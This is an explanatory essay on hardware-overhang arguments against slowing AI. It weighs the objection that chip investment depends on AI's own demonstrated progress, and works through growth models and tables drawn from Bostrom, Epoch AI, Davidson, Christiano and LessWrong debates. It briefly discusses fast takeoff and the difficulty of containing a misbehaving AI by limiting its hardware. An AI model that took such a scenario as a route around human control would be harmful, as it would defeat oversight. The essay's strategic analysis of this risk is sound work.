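# Endogenous compute investment as an objection to hardware-overhang arguments

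## What a hardware overhang is and why it is thought dangerous

A hardware overhang, or compute overhang, is a supply of available computing power well beyond what current AI development uses. The worry is that AI could improve very abruptly once the obstacle to using that power, such as a missing idea, a law or a company's own caution, goes away. Some people conclude that slowing AI down is dangerous, because computers keep getting cheaper and more numerous during the delay, which makes the jump at the end larger. The main objection is that much of this computing power exists only because AI systems did impressive things and investors then paid for more chips, so slowing AI may also slow the growth in chips. Economists would call such investment endogenous, meaning that it depends on the AI progress it helps produce.

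### Basic terms

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. They measure it in chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication). The compute stock is all the AI-capable computing power that exists at a given date, whether busy or idle.

Developers train a model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, by feeding it data and changing those numbers until its output improves. The research group Epoch AI assumes in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* that a large training run lasts two to nine months. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time somebody gives it a question or a task. A single use takes very little computation compared with the training run.

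Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people can do. There is no universally accepted definition, but the exact threshold matters little here. Takeoff speed, or how fast AI goes from about that level to far beyond it, matters more. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes, hours or days). He measured from when a machine matches an ordinary adult to when it vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity.

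### Three meanings of "overhang"

In the oldest sense of the term, a hardware overhang exists when there is enough hardware to run AGI before anyone has the software. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, imagine that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult" to find. By the time someone finds them, cheap hardware is widespread, and copies of the AI could soon outnumber people. Suppose, for illustration, that in some year the hardware for one human-level program costs $100 million, and no project can spend more than that. If the software is found that year, its owner can run one copy. If it is found nine years later, and computing power per dollar has doubled every 18 months, the same money pays for 64 copies.

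More recent writers often use "overhang" differently, to mean that developers could quickly enlarge their training runs if they wanted to and nobody stopped them. Suppose a government bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and when the ban ends the leading company can get enough chips for a run of 10²⁸. Its room to scale, the factor by which it could quickly increase its training compute using existing chips, is then 100. *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses the word this way and suggests measuring overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute, which would be two in this example.

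How quickly a project can scale depends on where its chips come from. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that a customer can rent hundreds or low thousands of GPUs almost at once, enough for a run of around 10²⁴ FLOP, while a new chip factory takes four to five years. Room to scale quickly therefore includes only existing chips that the project can rent, buy or move from other work, not chips it would have to order and wait for. Even a large stock of compute may leave little room to scale, since other users may be occupying the chips and the project would have to outbid them.

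The remaining meaning concerns the gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it. The chips that trained a model can run many copies of it as soon as training ends. A commenter on the AI Impacts post guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 10,000 GPUs to train and about 8 to run, so the training cluster could hold 1,250 copies. The commenter added that the gap widens with size, because developers enlarge the data along with the model. A model three times as large needs about nine times as many GPUs to train but only three times as many to run, which would be 90,000 GPUs against 24, or 3,750 copies. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) expects the hardware that trains an AGI-level language model to run millions of instances at once. These estimates may differ partly because of how copies are counted, since one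 loaded copy can work on many requests at the same time.

Bostrom's definition of a hardware overhang combines two meanings of the term that are easy to confuse. He writes that when human-level software arrives, there may already be enough computing power "to run vast numbers of copies at great speed". That covers both hardware that predates the software and hardware that can run many copies. A long wait for the software produces the first, but the capacity to run many copies doesn't depend on a wait. Training a model takes so much more compute than running it that this capacity would exist at the end of a large training run in any year. Anyone who cites the million copies as a reason not to delay AI therefore has to show that delay increases that number.

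Zach Stein-Perlman, who also wrote the AI Impacts post, had complained in *Taboo "compute overhang"* that researchers used several definitions of the term. When he asked friends what it meant, they disagreed. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this concept was useless because arbitrarily good methods would need very little hardware, so a claim about sufficient hardware is meaningless unless it specifies how good the methods are. He preferred the definition based on training runs that could quickly grow, though his first advice was to avoid the term or define it every time.

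His objection works against the bare claim that "the hardware is already here". It works less well against Bostrom, who compares the software people actually write with the hardware that exists at the time, so he doesn't need the idea of arbitrarily good methods. One commenter also defended a version of the concept that Stein-Perlman had dismissed, in which researchers may be one or a few findable insights away from building AGI with far less compute than today's largest runs use. That possibility is hard to estimate, but it is still meaningful.

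The same commenter noticed a second source of confusion, which is when takeoff starts. Bostrom's takeoff begins once AGI exists, but the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano popularised a picture in which it is already under way by then. An overhang can therefore exist before or after AGI. Before AGI, the question is whether somebody finds an algorithm sufficient for AGI while training runs are still well short of the largest attainable size. After AGI, the question is really about software, and the commenter asked how much more intelligence an AI could get out of the same compute by improving its own code.

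### The argument, step by step

With the terms fixed, the case against delay looks like this:

1. The compute stock grows with calendar time.
2. It grows at the same rate whether or not anybody slows AI development.
3. The larger the unused part of the stock when AGI arrives, the faster the takeoff.
4. A faster takeoff is more dangerous.
5. So slowing AI now raises the danger later, and advancing capability early can lower it.

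In the early half of step 5, developers use hardware as it becomes available. If they keep using as much as they can afford, little hardware sits idle when AGI arrives. A ban on large training runs gives the argument a second form, in which the jump comes when the ban ends, possibly while AI is still some way short of AGI. Premise 3 then needs rewording, but the argument's structure stays the same.

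Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, came close to stating the whole argument in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about a conference talk he had given with Carl Shulman. Shulman and Sandberg's paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), discusses an older forecast that hardware more powerful than the brain would become cheap within several decades and the software would follow within two decades, so human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060. The software is the least certain step in this forecast. Sandberg pointed out that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He suggested that progress may depend on rare insights that more people and faster machines do little to speed up.

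Sandberg then asked what each view implies about the arrival of human-level AI. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first such AI will run on about the biggest machine its makers can afford, leaving little capacity for extra copies, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will have kept improving long after it was good enough, and the breakthrough will set off a sharp jump. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition. He considered removing the software limits now as one remedy, though he presumed this would be very hard. In 2023, OpenAI used a version of this reasoning to explain why it preferred AGI to come sooner.

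Bostrom supplied much of the material for premises 3 and 4 but did not draw this conclusion. He thought faster hardware progress was probably bad, partly because it makes overhangs more likely, and that an earlier arrival of machine intelligence was probably bad too, because it leaves less time to work out how to control it. He did discuss an argument similar to step 5, which he found in Eric Drexler's writing on molecular nanotechnology. On that argument, serious work on a dangerous technology should start early, from a low base, so that society has a long time to take it seriously and prepare. Bostrom said he was not endorsing it.

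### Why unused hardware might speed up takeoff

Bostrom's reason for premise 3 fits in one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. He offers the formula as a way of organising the question and gives it no units. An overhang lowers recalcitrance, since a project with working software can become more capable just by getting more machines. A system that first runs on a personal computer could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. Bostrom guessed that buying hardware might add several orders of magnitude of computing power, and custom chips one or two more. A large stock of unused hardware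 also lets a project grow without waiting for new factories, which normally take years to build.

He also explained why fast hardware progress tends to create a hardware overhang. When chips improve quickly, programmers spend fewer hours exploiting each generation before the next arrives, so they are less likely to find the winning approach on the weakest machine that could have run it.

The argument has weaknesses, and Bostrom conceded two of them. More hardware clearly makes it possible to run more copies of an AI system, or faster ones, but he thought it less straightforward whether it also improves the quality of the system's thinking. He also allowed that the first human-level system might come from a big project using expensive supercomputers that nobody can cheaply add to, in which case a slow takeoff remains possible. This second concession matters more now than in 2014, because the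 leading AI companies train their models on some of the largest computer installations in the world.

The Vanderbilt University philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes the growth assumptions behind fast takeoff. If he is right, spare hardware would still give a one-off gain but need not start an intelligence explosion. By contrast, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts the chance at about 60% that, once AI automates AI research, more than three years of progress will happen in less than one. This forecast is about software improvements, so it doesn't require an overhang, although a larger stock of hardware would give the improved software more to run on.

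### Why a faster takeoff might be more dangerous

Premise 4 is appealing mainly because institutions are slow. In a takeoff that lasts decades, people have time to replace failed policies, train experts and negotiate treaties. In one that lasts days, Bostrom argues, the outcome depends on whatever preparations were already in place. Sandberg similarly feared that societies would be unprepared for a sudden breakthrough, that there would be little time to make the AI docile, and that the large prize for moving first would tempt developers to skimp on safety.

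An overhang also makes it harder to contain a misbehaving AI by limiting the hardware it can reach, because the faster each processor is, the fewer the AI needs. Cheap, powerful hardware also helps small projects catch up with big ones, and Bostrom suspected that small projects might be less likely to solve the control problem. Leaked software is a related worry. In its reply to the commenter on GPT-4, AI Impacts noted that after one training run, anyone who holds the model's weights (its trained numbers) could run in bulk a capability that nobody had before.

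Bostrom saw one advantage in a fast takeoff. It makes a single decision-making body more likely to end up in charge of the world, which he thought might prevent disastrous failures of coordination afterwards. Premise 4 therefore rests on a judgement about which dangers are worse, and most defenders of the overhang argument make that judgement without much hesitation.

### The premise in dispute

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a dollar buys 16 times as much computing power after a six-year delay. The dispute is over Premise 2, which treats growth in compute as exogenous, meaning that it would happen regardless of what AI developers do or demonstrate.

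The early writers mostly took continued hardware progress for granted. Muehlhauser and Bostrom supposed that Moore's law would continue. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing it, then asked who would want to. Bostrom thought it "difficult to have much leverage on the rate of hardware advancement". This view was sensible at the time, because offices, households and phone makers were buying the chips, and AI research was a minor customer that mostly benefited from progress others had paid for.

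Yet Bostrom's book also describes the opposite mechanism, in which a spike in demand after the arrival of human-level AI would raise production in existing chip factories and lead to the construction of new ones. At that point, the spike could only make the takeoff faster. Premise 2 is doubtful if much weaker systems can set off the same kind of spending years earlier. One commenter under Stein-Perlman's post thought this was already happening, with useful components that fall short of AGI attracting investment and raising the production of computing hardware.

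## The objection: computing power grows because AI shows what it can do

Critics of premise 2 reply that companies buy many of their chips because earlier AI systems impressed them or made money. If those systems had come later, the orders would have come later too, so this part of the growth in computing power depends on AI progress.

Critics can make a weaker or a stronger claim. The weaker claim is that a delay adds less computing power than a straight extrapolation suggests. If the stock of computing power were on course to grow 14-fold in three years, mostly because of AI's own success, it might grow only two- or threefold during a three-year delay. The stronger claim is that a delay can leave the world with less computing power when AGI arrives than it would have had without the delay. This is harder to establish because chip building continues each year before AGI, so the claim requires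 AGI to arrive not much later than it otherwise would.

Jeffrey Heninger made the objection in December 2023, in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* AI is one of the major markets for GPUs and the only market for TPUs (Google's AI chips), so he expected regulation of AI to slow progress in both.

Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a case where outside events stopped a technology and better inputs then made it leap forward. The closest match was the land speed record, where the Second World War halted progress in 1939. Engineers went on developing jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and two years of extremely rapid progress followed. Jet engines had kept improving without very fast cars because those cars account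 for almost none of the demand for them. Chips would behave the same way only if AI accounted for a similarly small share of chip demand.

We can't infer from one match in several hundred graphs how often imposed pauses end in a jump, because many of the slowdowns he found, such as those in optical cables and particle accelerators, had technical causes. The jet engine case is more useful for illustrating what premise 2 requires.

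### From a demonstration to a data centre

The process starts with a capability demonstration, meaning a release or result that changes what investors and firms believe AI can do. It can raise spending by changing expectations or by bringing in revenue. New technologies often make no profit for years, so they depend on investors' belief that they eventually will. Heninger notes that venture capital can leave quickly when that belief weakens, while skilled people leave and return more slowly. Revenue gives a company money to spend and makes it easier to borrow.

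The company, or a cloud provider that expects to rent computers to it, then orders chips. If the factories are already at full capacity, the extra money at first mostly raises prices and moves chips from one customer to another. The total number of chips grows faster only after manufacturers expand. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, cites 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of a chip factory's construction to production. Epoch's separate estimate for a new factory is four to five years, and planning may account for some of the difference. Suppliers of fast memory for the chips and electricity for the data centers also have to expand.

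How strongly supply responds was disputed in the comments on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people interested in AI safety write. The post was written in August 2023, during a GPU shortage, and published later. It mainly argues that a pause in large training runs would reduce investment in nearly everything AI progress needs, including chip research, chip production, algorithms and staff. It treats the shortage as strong evidence that no sudden jump would follow a pause.

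One commenter thought a shortage suggested the opposite. The author replied that the manufacturer had been cautious even in a boom and might become more so if its largest customers cut their orders. The commenter suggested instead that there are physical limits on how fast anyone can build things, and that a near-monopolist like Nvidia makes more money by producing less. Another participant thought that the supply chain and scarce expertise limited hardware progress more than demand did.

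The shortage alone shows that customers wanted more chips than they could get, but not how many more chips their money would eventually produce. If factories couldn't expand, a capability demonstration would mainly raise prices, and delaying it would leave the number of chips about the same. If factories could expand within a few years, the same demonstration would add a great deal of computing power. The objection is therefore stronger over several years than over several months.

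### The blunt version on LessWrong

yams, in *yams's shortform*, a LessWrong page for brief posts, asked people to drop the overhang argument altogether. It had been weak to begin with, yams wrote, and was now almost indefensible because AI progress had "wildly accelerated chip manufacture". The post is two sentences long and leaves most of the reasoning to the reader. Filled in, it might go like this:

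1. AI progress has greatly accelerated chip manufacture.
2. If AI had progressed more slowly, chip manufacture would have grown more slowly.
3. The same relationship will hold in the coming years, so slowing AI now would slow chip manufacture from now on.
4. The effect is large compared with the growth in computing power that would happen anyway.
5. So a delay would leave little or no extra computing power for a later jump.

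Only the first step appears in the post. The second is a causal claim, and it could be false even if AI and chip output rose together. The third could be false even if the second is true, because a factory built during a period of enthusiasm for AI doesn't close when the enthusiasm fades. The fourth step needs numbers to support it.

If all five steps hold, the argument for hurrying AI to keep hardware from piling up fails, but there could still be an overhang. Existing chips remain available, and developers can still run many copies of a trained model. One person who replied to yams agreed that rushing to AGI to avoid an overhang was a bad idea, but for a different reason. This person thought the world was already deep in an overhang, because current learning algorithms are very inefficient and developers will be able to run millions of copies of any model they produce. Pointing out that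 AI progress induces investment doesn't answer that concern, and such investment may well have paid for many of the existing chips.

The person who wrote the August 2023 post also replied. They had tried to make a similar argument and weren't sure it had come across, but thought later events had strengthened it, citing attempts to build and restart nuclear power plants for nearby data centres. Another commenter, apparently yams, answered by picking out the passage they considered most important in the older post. According to that passage, anyone who thinks an overhang would outweigh the benefits of a pause is claiming that a second-order effect is larger than the first-order one, which is sometimes true but should be presumed false until somebody has examined the details. The commenter concluded that people who bring up overhang have the burden of showing that it matters for the proposal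 under discussion.

It also conceded that some ways of pausing would have real downsides of this kind, and that some advocates of a pause avoid looking at them. According to yams, overhang is "a footnote to double check the numbers" on a particular pause proposal, and people wrongly use it as a decisive argument against any pause.

This is a sensible default, but calling an effect "second-order" doesn't establish its size. A delay directly adds time, and an overhang could cancel some of it by speeding up later progress. Whether it cancels a tenth of that time or all of it depends on growth rates, which a critic who relies on induced investment also has to estimate. The 2023 post does give a condition for the overhang to outweigh the delay's benefit. If AI would otherwise have spent a couple of years moving through its most dangerous stretch, developers would have to use up the overhang in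 months, or a year at most, for safety researchers to lose much working time with advanced models. The author doubted that anyone could use it up that quickly, since research, infrastructure and staff would all have fallen behind as well.

Someone else in the yams thread defended a narrower worry. Suppose governments pause AI only after it has caused mass unemployment, when it is already close to automating AI research. If the pause limits computing power but not research on algorithms, even a small improvement in algorithms might make the limit useless. In response, yams listed what a person would need to believe for this to matter in a general discussion of pauses:

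- Mass unemployment is by far the likeliest trigger for a pause.
- AI that causes so much unemployment is on the verge of automating AI research.
- The pause lasts long enough for the compute stock to grow.
- It is too short for useful safety research before better algorithms defeat it.

yams thought the combination unlikely. The other person found the first two conditions fairly likely and was much less confident about the last two. The compute stock appears in only one of the four, so the scenario depends at least as much on algorithms as on an overhang of chips.

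### Which growth would happen anyway

The amount of new computing power added each year depends on how much people spend on hardware and how much computation each dollar buys (price-performance). Price-performance looks like the exogenous factor, since engineers were making chips cheaper long before AI was an important source of demand. Epoch AI has estimated that price-performance doubles about every two and a half years, or grows about 1.32x a year.

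But better chips add to the compute stock only when somebody buys them. *GATE* distinguishes software from hardware for this reason. A better algorithm makes every existing chip more useful, while a better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards. If AI companies stopped buying chips for three years, better ones would be available at the end, but the companies would still have to order them and wait. Improvements in price-performance therefore count fully as exogenous growth in the stock only if other customers keep spending.

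Price-performance also depends partly on AI spending. In GATE, it improves at the following rate:

growth rate of H = θ · H^(−φ) · R^λ

H is the computation that a dollar of hardware buys, and R is spending on hardware research. The constant θ sets the overall pace of progress, φ determines whether progress becomes harder or easier as chips improve, and λ determines how strongly the pace responds to research spending. If λ were 0.5, halving research spending would reduce the growth rate by about 29%. Any research spending that chip companies fund from AI sales is induced, and so is its effect on price-performance.

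Commenters on the 2023 post stressed that Nvidia also makes graphics cards for video games, and that the games market built up the hardware AI later used. They added that demand for running existing models would keep growing even if large training runs stopped. Gaming demand is clearly exogenous. Demand from users of existing AI models is harder to classify. It exists only because AI succeeded, but those users would remain if training later paused, so past AI progress can lead to chip orders that don't depend on future progress.

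The commenter who discussed the shortage estimated the jump after a three-year pause. In this example, three new generations of chips each bring a fourfold improvement, so a dollar buys 64 times as much computation. Algorithms improve by another factor of 64, and the amount the largest developers are willing to spend doubles each year, for a further factor of 8. Together, these make the first training run after the pause about 32,000 times larger.

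Most of this number comes from doubtful assumptions. The fourfold gain per generation comes from comparing two consumer graphics cards, but a doubling every two and a half years gives only 2.3x in three years. Studies that *GATE* cites find that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months, so algorithms would contribute a factor of about 5 to 16. The factor of 8 assumes that AI budgets would keep rising through the pause. The commenter expected this because the economic value of existing models would become more obvious with time, but the critics dispute that. Without the factor of 8, and with the slower rates, the jump is about 11- to 37-fold. That would still be abrupt, and better algorithms would account for most of it.

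### A small model of the compute stock

A simple formula shows when induced growth merely weakens the overhang argument and when it reverses it. Let T be the year AGI arrives and D the year of the capability demonstration that sets off the investment. Both count from a common starting date, when the stock equals 1. The stock when AGI arrives is then

S = exp(g0·T + gi·(T − D))

Here g0 is the exogenous growth rate, which applies throughout, and gi is the extra growth that begins with the demonstration. The formula applies only if the demonstration comes before AGI.

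For illustration, suppose that exogenous growth multiplies the stock by 1.35 each year and induced growth multiplies it by a further 1.8, so that after the demonstration the stock grows 2.43x a year. Suppose also that a policy delays the demonstration by three years. The table compares the stock at AGI's arrival with what it would have been without the policy. Under fixed growth, the stock grows 2.43x a year regardless of the policy, as premise 2 requires.

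| How much later AGI arrives | Stock under fixed growth | Stock with induced growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.4x | 0.42x |
| 2 years | 5.9x | 1.01x |
| 3 years | 14x | 2.5x |

If AGI is delayed by the full three years, the stock gets three more years of exogenous growth and the same induced growth, so it is 1.35³, or about 2.5, times as large as it would have been without the delay. If AGI is delayed by only one year, the stock gains one year of total growth but loses three years of induced growth, so it is 2.43 / 1.8³, or about 0.42, times as large.

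The break-even point follows from the same reasoning. If the demonstration comes d years later and AGI comes s years later, the logarithm of the stock changes by

(g0 + gi)·s − gi·d

This is negative, and the stock is smaller, whenever s/d is less than gi/(g0 + gi), which is 66% with the rates in the example. A three-year delay in the demonstration therefore reduces the stock if it postpones AGI by less than about two years.

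The result depends heavily on the split between exogenous and induced growth. If the total is still 2.43x a year, but exogenous growth accounts for 2x and induced growth for the remaining 1.2x or so, the break-even point falls to 22%, and a three-year slip makes the stock 8 times larger. Showing that AI increases chip production is therefore not enough to show that delay reduces the overhang.

How long AGI is delayed depends on what is holding it back. If AGI arrives as soon as the stock of chips reaches a fixed size, the stock at arrival can't change, so the delay must equal the break-even of about two years. If algorithms also improve independently, AGI needs fewer chips the later it comes. Suppose the requirement halves every year. AGI is then delayed by only about 1.1 years, and the stock at arrival is 0.46 times as large. But each chip would do about twice as much useful work, so the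 smaller stock might run as many copies of the AI as the larger one would have. If AGI instead requires a missing idea, and the policy delays the search for it by three years, the stock is 2.5 times larger. Sandberg's question about whether hardware or software is the bottleneck therefore matters as much to this objection as to the original argument.

The formula also assumes that investment grows at the same pace whenever it starts. A later demonstration might set off a faster build-up, because chips would be cheaper and the AI might be more impressive. Suppose AGI would have come five years after the original demonstration, and delaying the demonstration by three years delays AGI by two. With induced growth of 1.8x a year, the stock is almost unchanged, but if the later demonstration raises induced growth to 2.5x, the stock is 3.8 times as large. Lead times matter less, because the ratios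 stay the same if new factories always take the same time to open and AGI arrives after they open.

All of this assumes that the demonstration hasn't happened yet. Once it has, no policy can move D, and a pause would have to work by slowing investment already under way.

### How formal models treat investment

In January 2023, Tom Davidson released a compute-centric model of takeoff speeds that he built for the funder Open Philanthropy. It extends an earlier forecast in which algorithms and hardware improved at steady rates. Davidson made both depend on research spending and let AI do part of the research before AGI arrives. He measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them.

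In Davidson's model, investment speeds up at a single "wakeup" date. Until then, only a few adventurous investors pay for large training runs, and computing power grows at its existing rate. Afterwards everyone recognises AI's importance, and spending rises much faster. Davidson based the faster rate on wartime munitions spending and the semiconductor industry's fastest periods of growth. He guessed the wakeup would come around 2034. A single date is a simplification, but it works much like D in the small model above.

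Davidson expected investment to surge because the potential economic gain was so large. He estimated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, while annual research spending was about $100 billion on hardware and $20 billion on AI software. His median estimate for the length of takeoff was about three years, and he put the chance of it taking less than a year at about 25%. He also gave reasons it might be slower, including the difficulty of expanding chip production, which depends on a complicated supply chain.

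This model only partly supports the critics of premise 2. Investment follows capability, as they argue, but it also accelerates as AGI approaches, which shortens the takeoff. In Davidson's fastest scenarios, much of the acceleration comes from developers using a larger share of the world's existing chips. That depends on how much room they have to scale as well as on the total stock of chips.

Epoch AI's *GATE* models the feedback as continuous. Investment buys chips and research, the resulting computing power automates more tasks, and automation raises economic output. People then have more to invest, and the gains from automation give them more reason to invest it in AI. Users choose the assumptions, and the model calculates how investment, economic output, the share of tasks AI can do, and the split of computing power between training and inference change over time.

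In GATE, rapid expansion is also expensive. If a year's purchases increase the stock of computing power by a fraction x, each unit costs 1 + x + x²/3 times its normal price under illustrative settings (an adjustment parameter of 1 and a cost exponent of 3). Each unit therefore costs 2.3 times the normal price if the stock doubles in a year, and 7 times if it quadruples. Quadrupling the stock in one year costs three times as much in total as doubling it in each of two years, even before counting any improvement in chips. An industry that started late could catch up, but doing so quickly would be much more expensive.

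Existing chips also lose value in the model, at about 30% a year. If all purchases stopped, only about 41% of the stock would remain after three years. This probably overstates the effect of a pause, because the 30% includes obsolescence as well as physical failure. An obsolete chip that isn't worth running beside newer ones still works and could be used when the pause ended.

Neither model tests the objection, because both modellers assumed that investment responds to AI. GATE's standard version leaves out the first step of the critics' story. A benevolent planner chooses all investment to maximise people's consumption over time and knows in advance how much automation a given amount of computing power will bring, so the planner doesn't need a surprising product to justify building data centres. An optional version adds uncertainty and lets investors revise their beliefs as they see what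 AI can do. Epoch expects uncertainty to make investment more moderate than under perfect foresight. A persuasive demonstration could then raise spending by removing some of the doubt, though investors who had anticipated it would already have started building.

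## Does early investment use up the overhang or enlarge it?

Defenders of the overhang argument can accept that AI's success pays for many of the chips and still keep their conclusion. Only unused capacity counts as overhang, and a company that orders chips because its last model sold well usually uses them as soon as they arrive. The investment can therefore add to the world's supply of chips while shrinking the overhang.

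Early investment shrinks the room to scale whenever the largest training run grows faster than the compute stock. Suppose the stock is 100 units and the largest run uses 1. A successful product brings in money, and a year later the stock is 250 units and the largest run uses 5. The stock has grown two and a half times, but the largest run has grown fivefold, so the room to scale has fallen from 100x to 50x. These figures assume that the largest project could get every chip. If it could get only a tenth of them in both years, its room would fall from 10x to 5x.

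The answer also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Consider two three-year scenarios that again start with a stock of 100 and a largest run of 1. In the first, the stock grows 2.43x a year, as in the earlier example, and the largest run grows 5x a year. In the second, developers keep their runs at the present size and the critics are completely right about investment, so induced growth stops at once and the stock grows only at the exogenous rate of 1.35x a year.

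| | Compute stock | Largest run | Room to scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 1 | 100x |
| After three years of normal growth | 1,435 | 125 | 11x |
| After three years of holding back | 246 | 1 | 246x |

Holding back leaves about a sixth as many chips but more than 20 times as much room to scale. Even if chip production stopped completely, there would be 100x of room instead of 11x. So showing that AI's success pays for chips doesn't address the worry about how far a single training run could leap.

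But the leap after holding back would end at a lower point, with a largest possible run of 246 units, compared with 1,435 on the normal path. In this example, someone who mainly fears a sudden change should prefer normal growth, while someone who mainly fears the total computing power an AI could use should prefer holding back.

### Christiano's case for spending more, earlier

Paul Christiano made a related argument in January 2023 while defending his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. He had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Some people in AI safety complained that it brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful and profitable, which is the same mechanism the critics describe.

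Part of Christiano's answer was that RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time and that somebody else would have developed it anyway. He also thought that avoiding it would create an overhang. If researchers hold back techniques that make models useful, people go on underestimating what the models can do. Progress slows, then speeds up abruptly when they realise their mistake. Likewise, if somebody slows the growth of training runs, they will grow faster later, from a lower level of spending. He thought a world where training transformative AI costs $10 billion was significantly better than one where it costs $1 billion.

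The more expensive run is presumably safer because it leaves less room for the budget to grow. If the decisive run costs $1 billion, several companies can soon raise $10 billion for the next one, but if it costs $10 billion, the same tenfold step takes $100 billion, which few companies can raise and which may buy more chips than factories can make. Christiano also believed that most of the effective safety work will happen once researchers can study systems close to being dangerous, so he valued time then more than time now.

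In his view, these effects "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF, which leaves some benefit. He didn't claim that they make delay harmful.

His first point is that the gap between what models can do and what people think they can do grows when models keep improving and nobody makes them useful. This counts more against withholding techniques or products than against training fewer models. His second point is about budgets, which can grow tenfold in a few months, but computing power can grow that fast only if there are enough chips to buy.

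In the stock model, Christiano's late awakening means faster induced growth after a later start. Suppose the capability demonstration would have come in year 0 and AGI in year 8, and a policy delays the demonstration to year 3 and AGI to year 9. If induced growth stays at 1.8x a year, the stock at AGI's arrival is 0.42 times what it would have been, which is the critics' result. If the late investors manage 2.4x a year, the ratio becomes

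1.35 × 2.4⁶ / 1.8⁸ ≈ 2.3

The factor of 1.35 comes from the additional year of exogenous growth, 2.4⁶ from the six years of fast investment between the late demonstration and AGI, and 1.8⁸ from the eight years of slower investment that those six years replace. The delay now enlarges the stock after all, by a factor of 2.3.

The result changes sign when induced growth is about 2.1x a year. This threshold is higher when the late boom has less time to catch up. If AGI would have come in year 5 and is delayed to year 6, the threshold is 2.4x a year.

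Such a boom would be expensive. If the stock of computing power grows 2.4x a year from investment and 1.35x from other causes, it grows 3.24x in total, instead of 2.43x. Under the illustrative costs in Epoch AI's GATE model, each unit of computing power would then cost about 4.9 times its normal price, instead of 3.1 times. Investors who have just seen persuasive evidence that AI works might pay that, but they would also have to wait for factories, so the reversal is easier to believe when AGI is still six years away than when it is three.

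### Is the overhang smaller now than it will be later?

In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz (2023) tried to set out the best case for moving early. They were reconstructing OpenAI's reasoning from outside the company, and neither fully believed it. In their reconstruction, a gradual takeoff is safer than a sudden one and more likely if AGI comes soon. A month during takeoff is also worth more than a month beforehand, the argument goes, because safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments can respond to what they have seen. It can therefore be worth giving up time before takeoff to get more time during it. They grant that a gradual takeoff that started late would be better still, if anyone could arrange it.

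The overhang is one of their reasons for the second step, along with the claim that a few mostly cautious Western companies can coordinate more easily than a larger future group. They find it plausible that the overhang is smaller now than it will be later, because new computing technology or a sudden increase in available capital could make the supply of computing power jump. A moratorium on large training runs would enlarge the overhang directly. They conclude that a leading company might do well to use up all the available overhang, even if AGI then comes sooner. The case is stronger if this brings AGI only moderately closer or makes takeoff much longer.

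The sudden increase in capital on that list is a problem because AI progress is one of its most likely causes. A company that uses up its overhang to build an impressive model may therefore set off the jump in supply it was trying to avoid. Hadshar and Lintz come close to this point in a footnote, saying that the overhang might not be lower now than later if competition between developers intensifies.

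One commenter objected that the post seemed to treat hardware progress as fixed and steady. They thought chip factories would be much easier to coordinate than software, since chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries and a few participants could slow it for everyone. This is a different argument for the critics' conclusion, in which hardware slows because somebody deliberately slows it, whether or not investors lose interest.

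Another commenter guessed that a six-month pause would gain six months at the current level of AI and lose three months at a higher level, assuming that algorithms and hardware contribute about equally to progress and that hardware keeps improving during the pause. By this estimate, the pause is worthwhile unless a month at the higher level is worth more than two at the current level.

Induced investment makes these terms more favorable to a pause. In the stock model, exogenous growth accounts for about a third of total hardware growth. If only that third continues during the pause, the pause loses about one later month instead of three, so it is a mistake only if a later month is worth more than six present ones. Someone else in the discussion thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as time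 before it. At that rate the pause is still a mistake, since it gains six present months and loses the equivalent of ten, but the loss is down from thirty. These are guesses, but they show that even a large induced share doesn't necessarily settle whether a pause is worthwhile.

### Chips in use can change jobs

Early investment may not use up the overhang, because chips already in use can often be switched to other work. For example, a company with 100 units of computing power, 20 for training models and 80 for serving customers, could make its next training run up to five times larger by turning customers away for a few months. It would lose revenue and customers, and some of the chips might be in small data centres with connections too slow for training. But a company that believed it was close to AGI might accept those drawbacks.

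Running copies of a new model is easier, because the company can load it onto the machines that served the old one and may not have to turn customers away. Commercial success therefore builds the fleet on which the first AGI could run, and the fact that those machines are all in use today does little to prevent that.

Factories that outlast a boom can also add a great deal to the stock, so some growth that was originally induced becomes, in effect, exogenous. Suppose the stock is 100 units and has been growing 2.43x a year, which means the factories added about 59 units in the past year. If investors now stop paying for expansion but the existing factories keep producing at the same rate, the stock reaches 277 after three years, slightly more than the 246 in the table above. This assumes that the chips don't improve and that none wear out.

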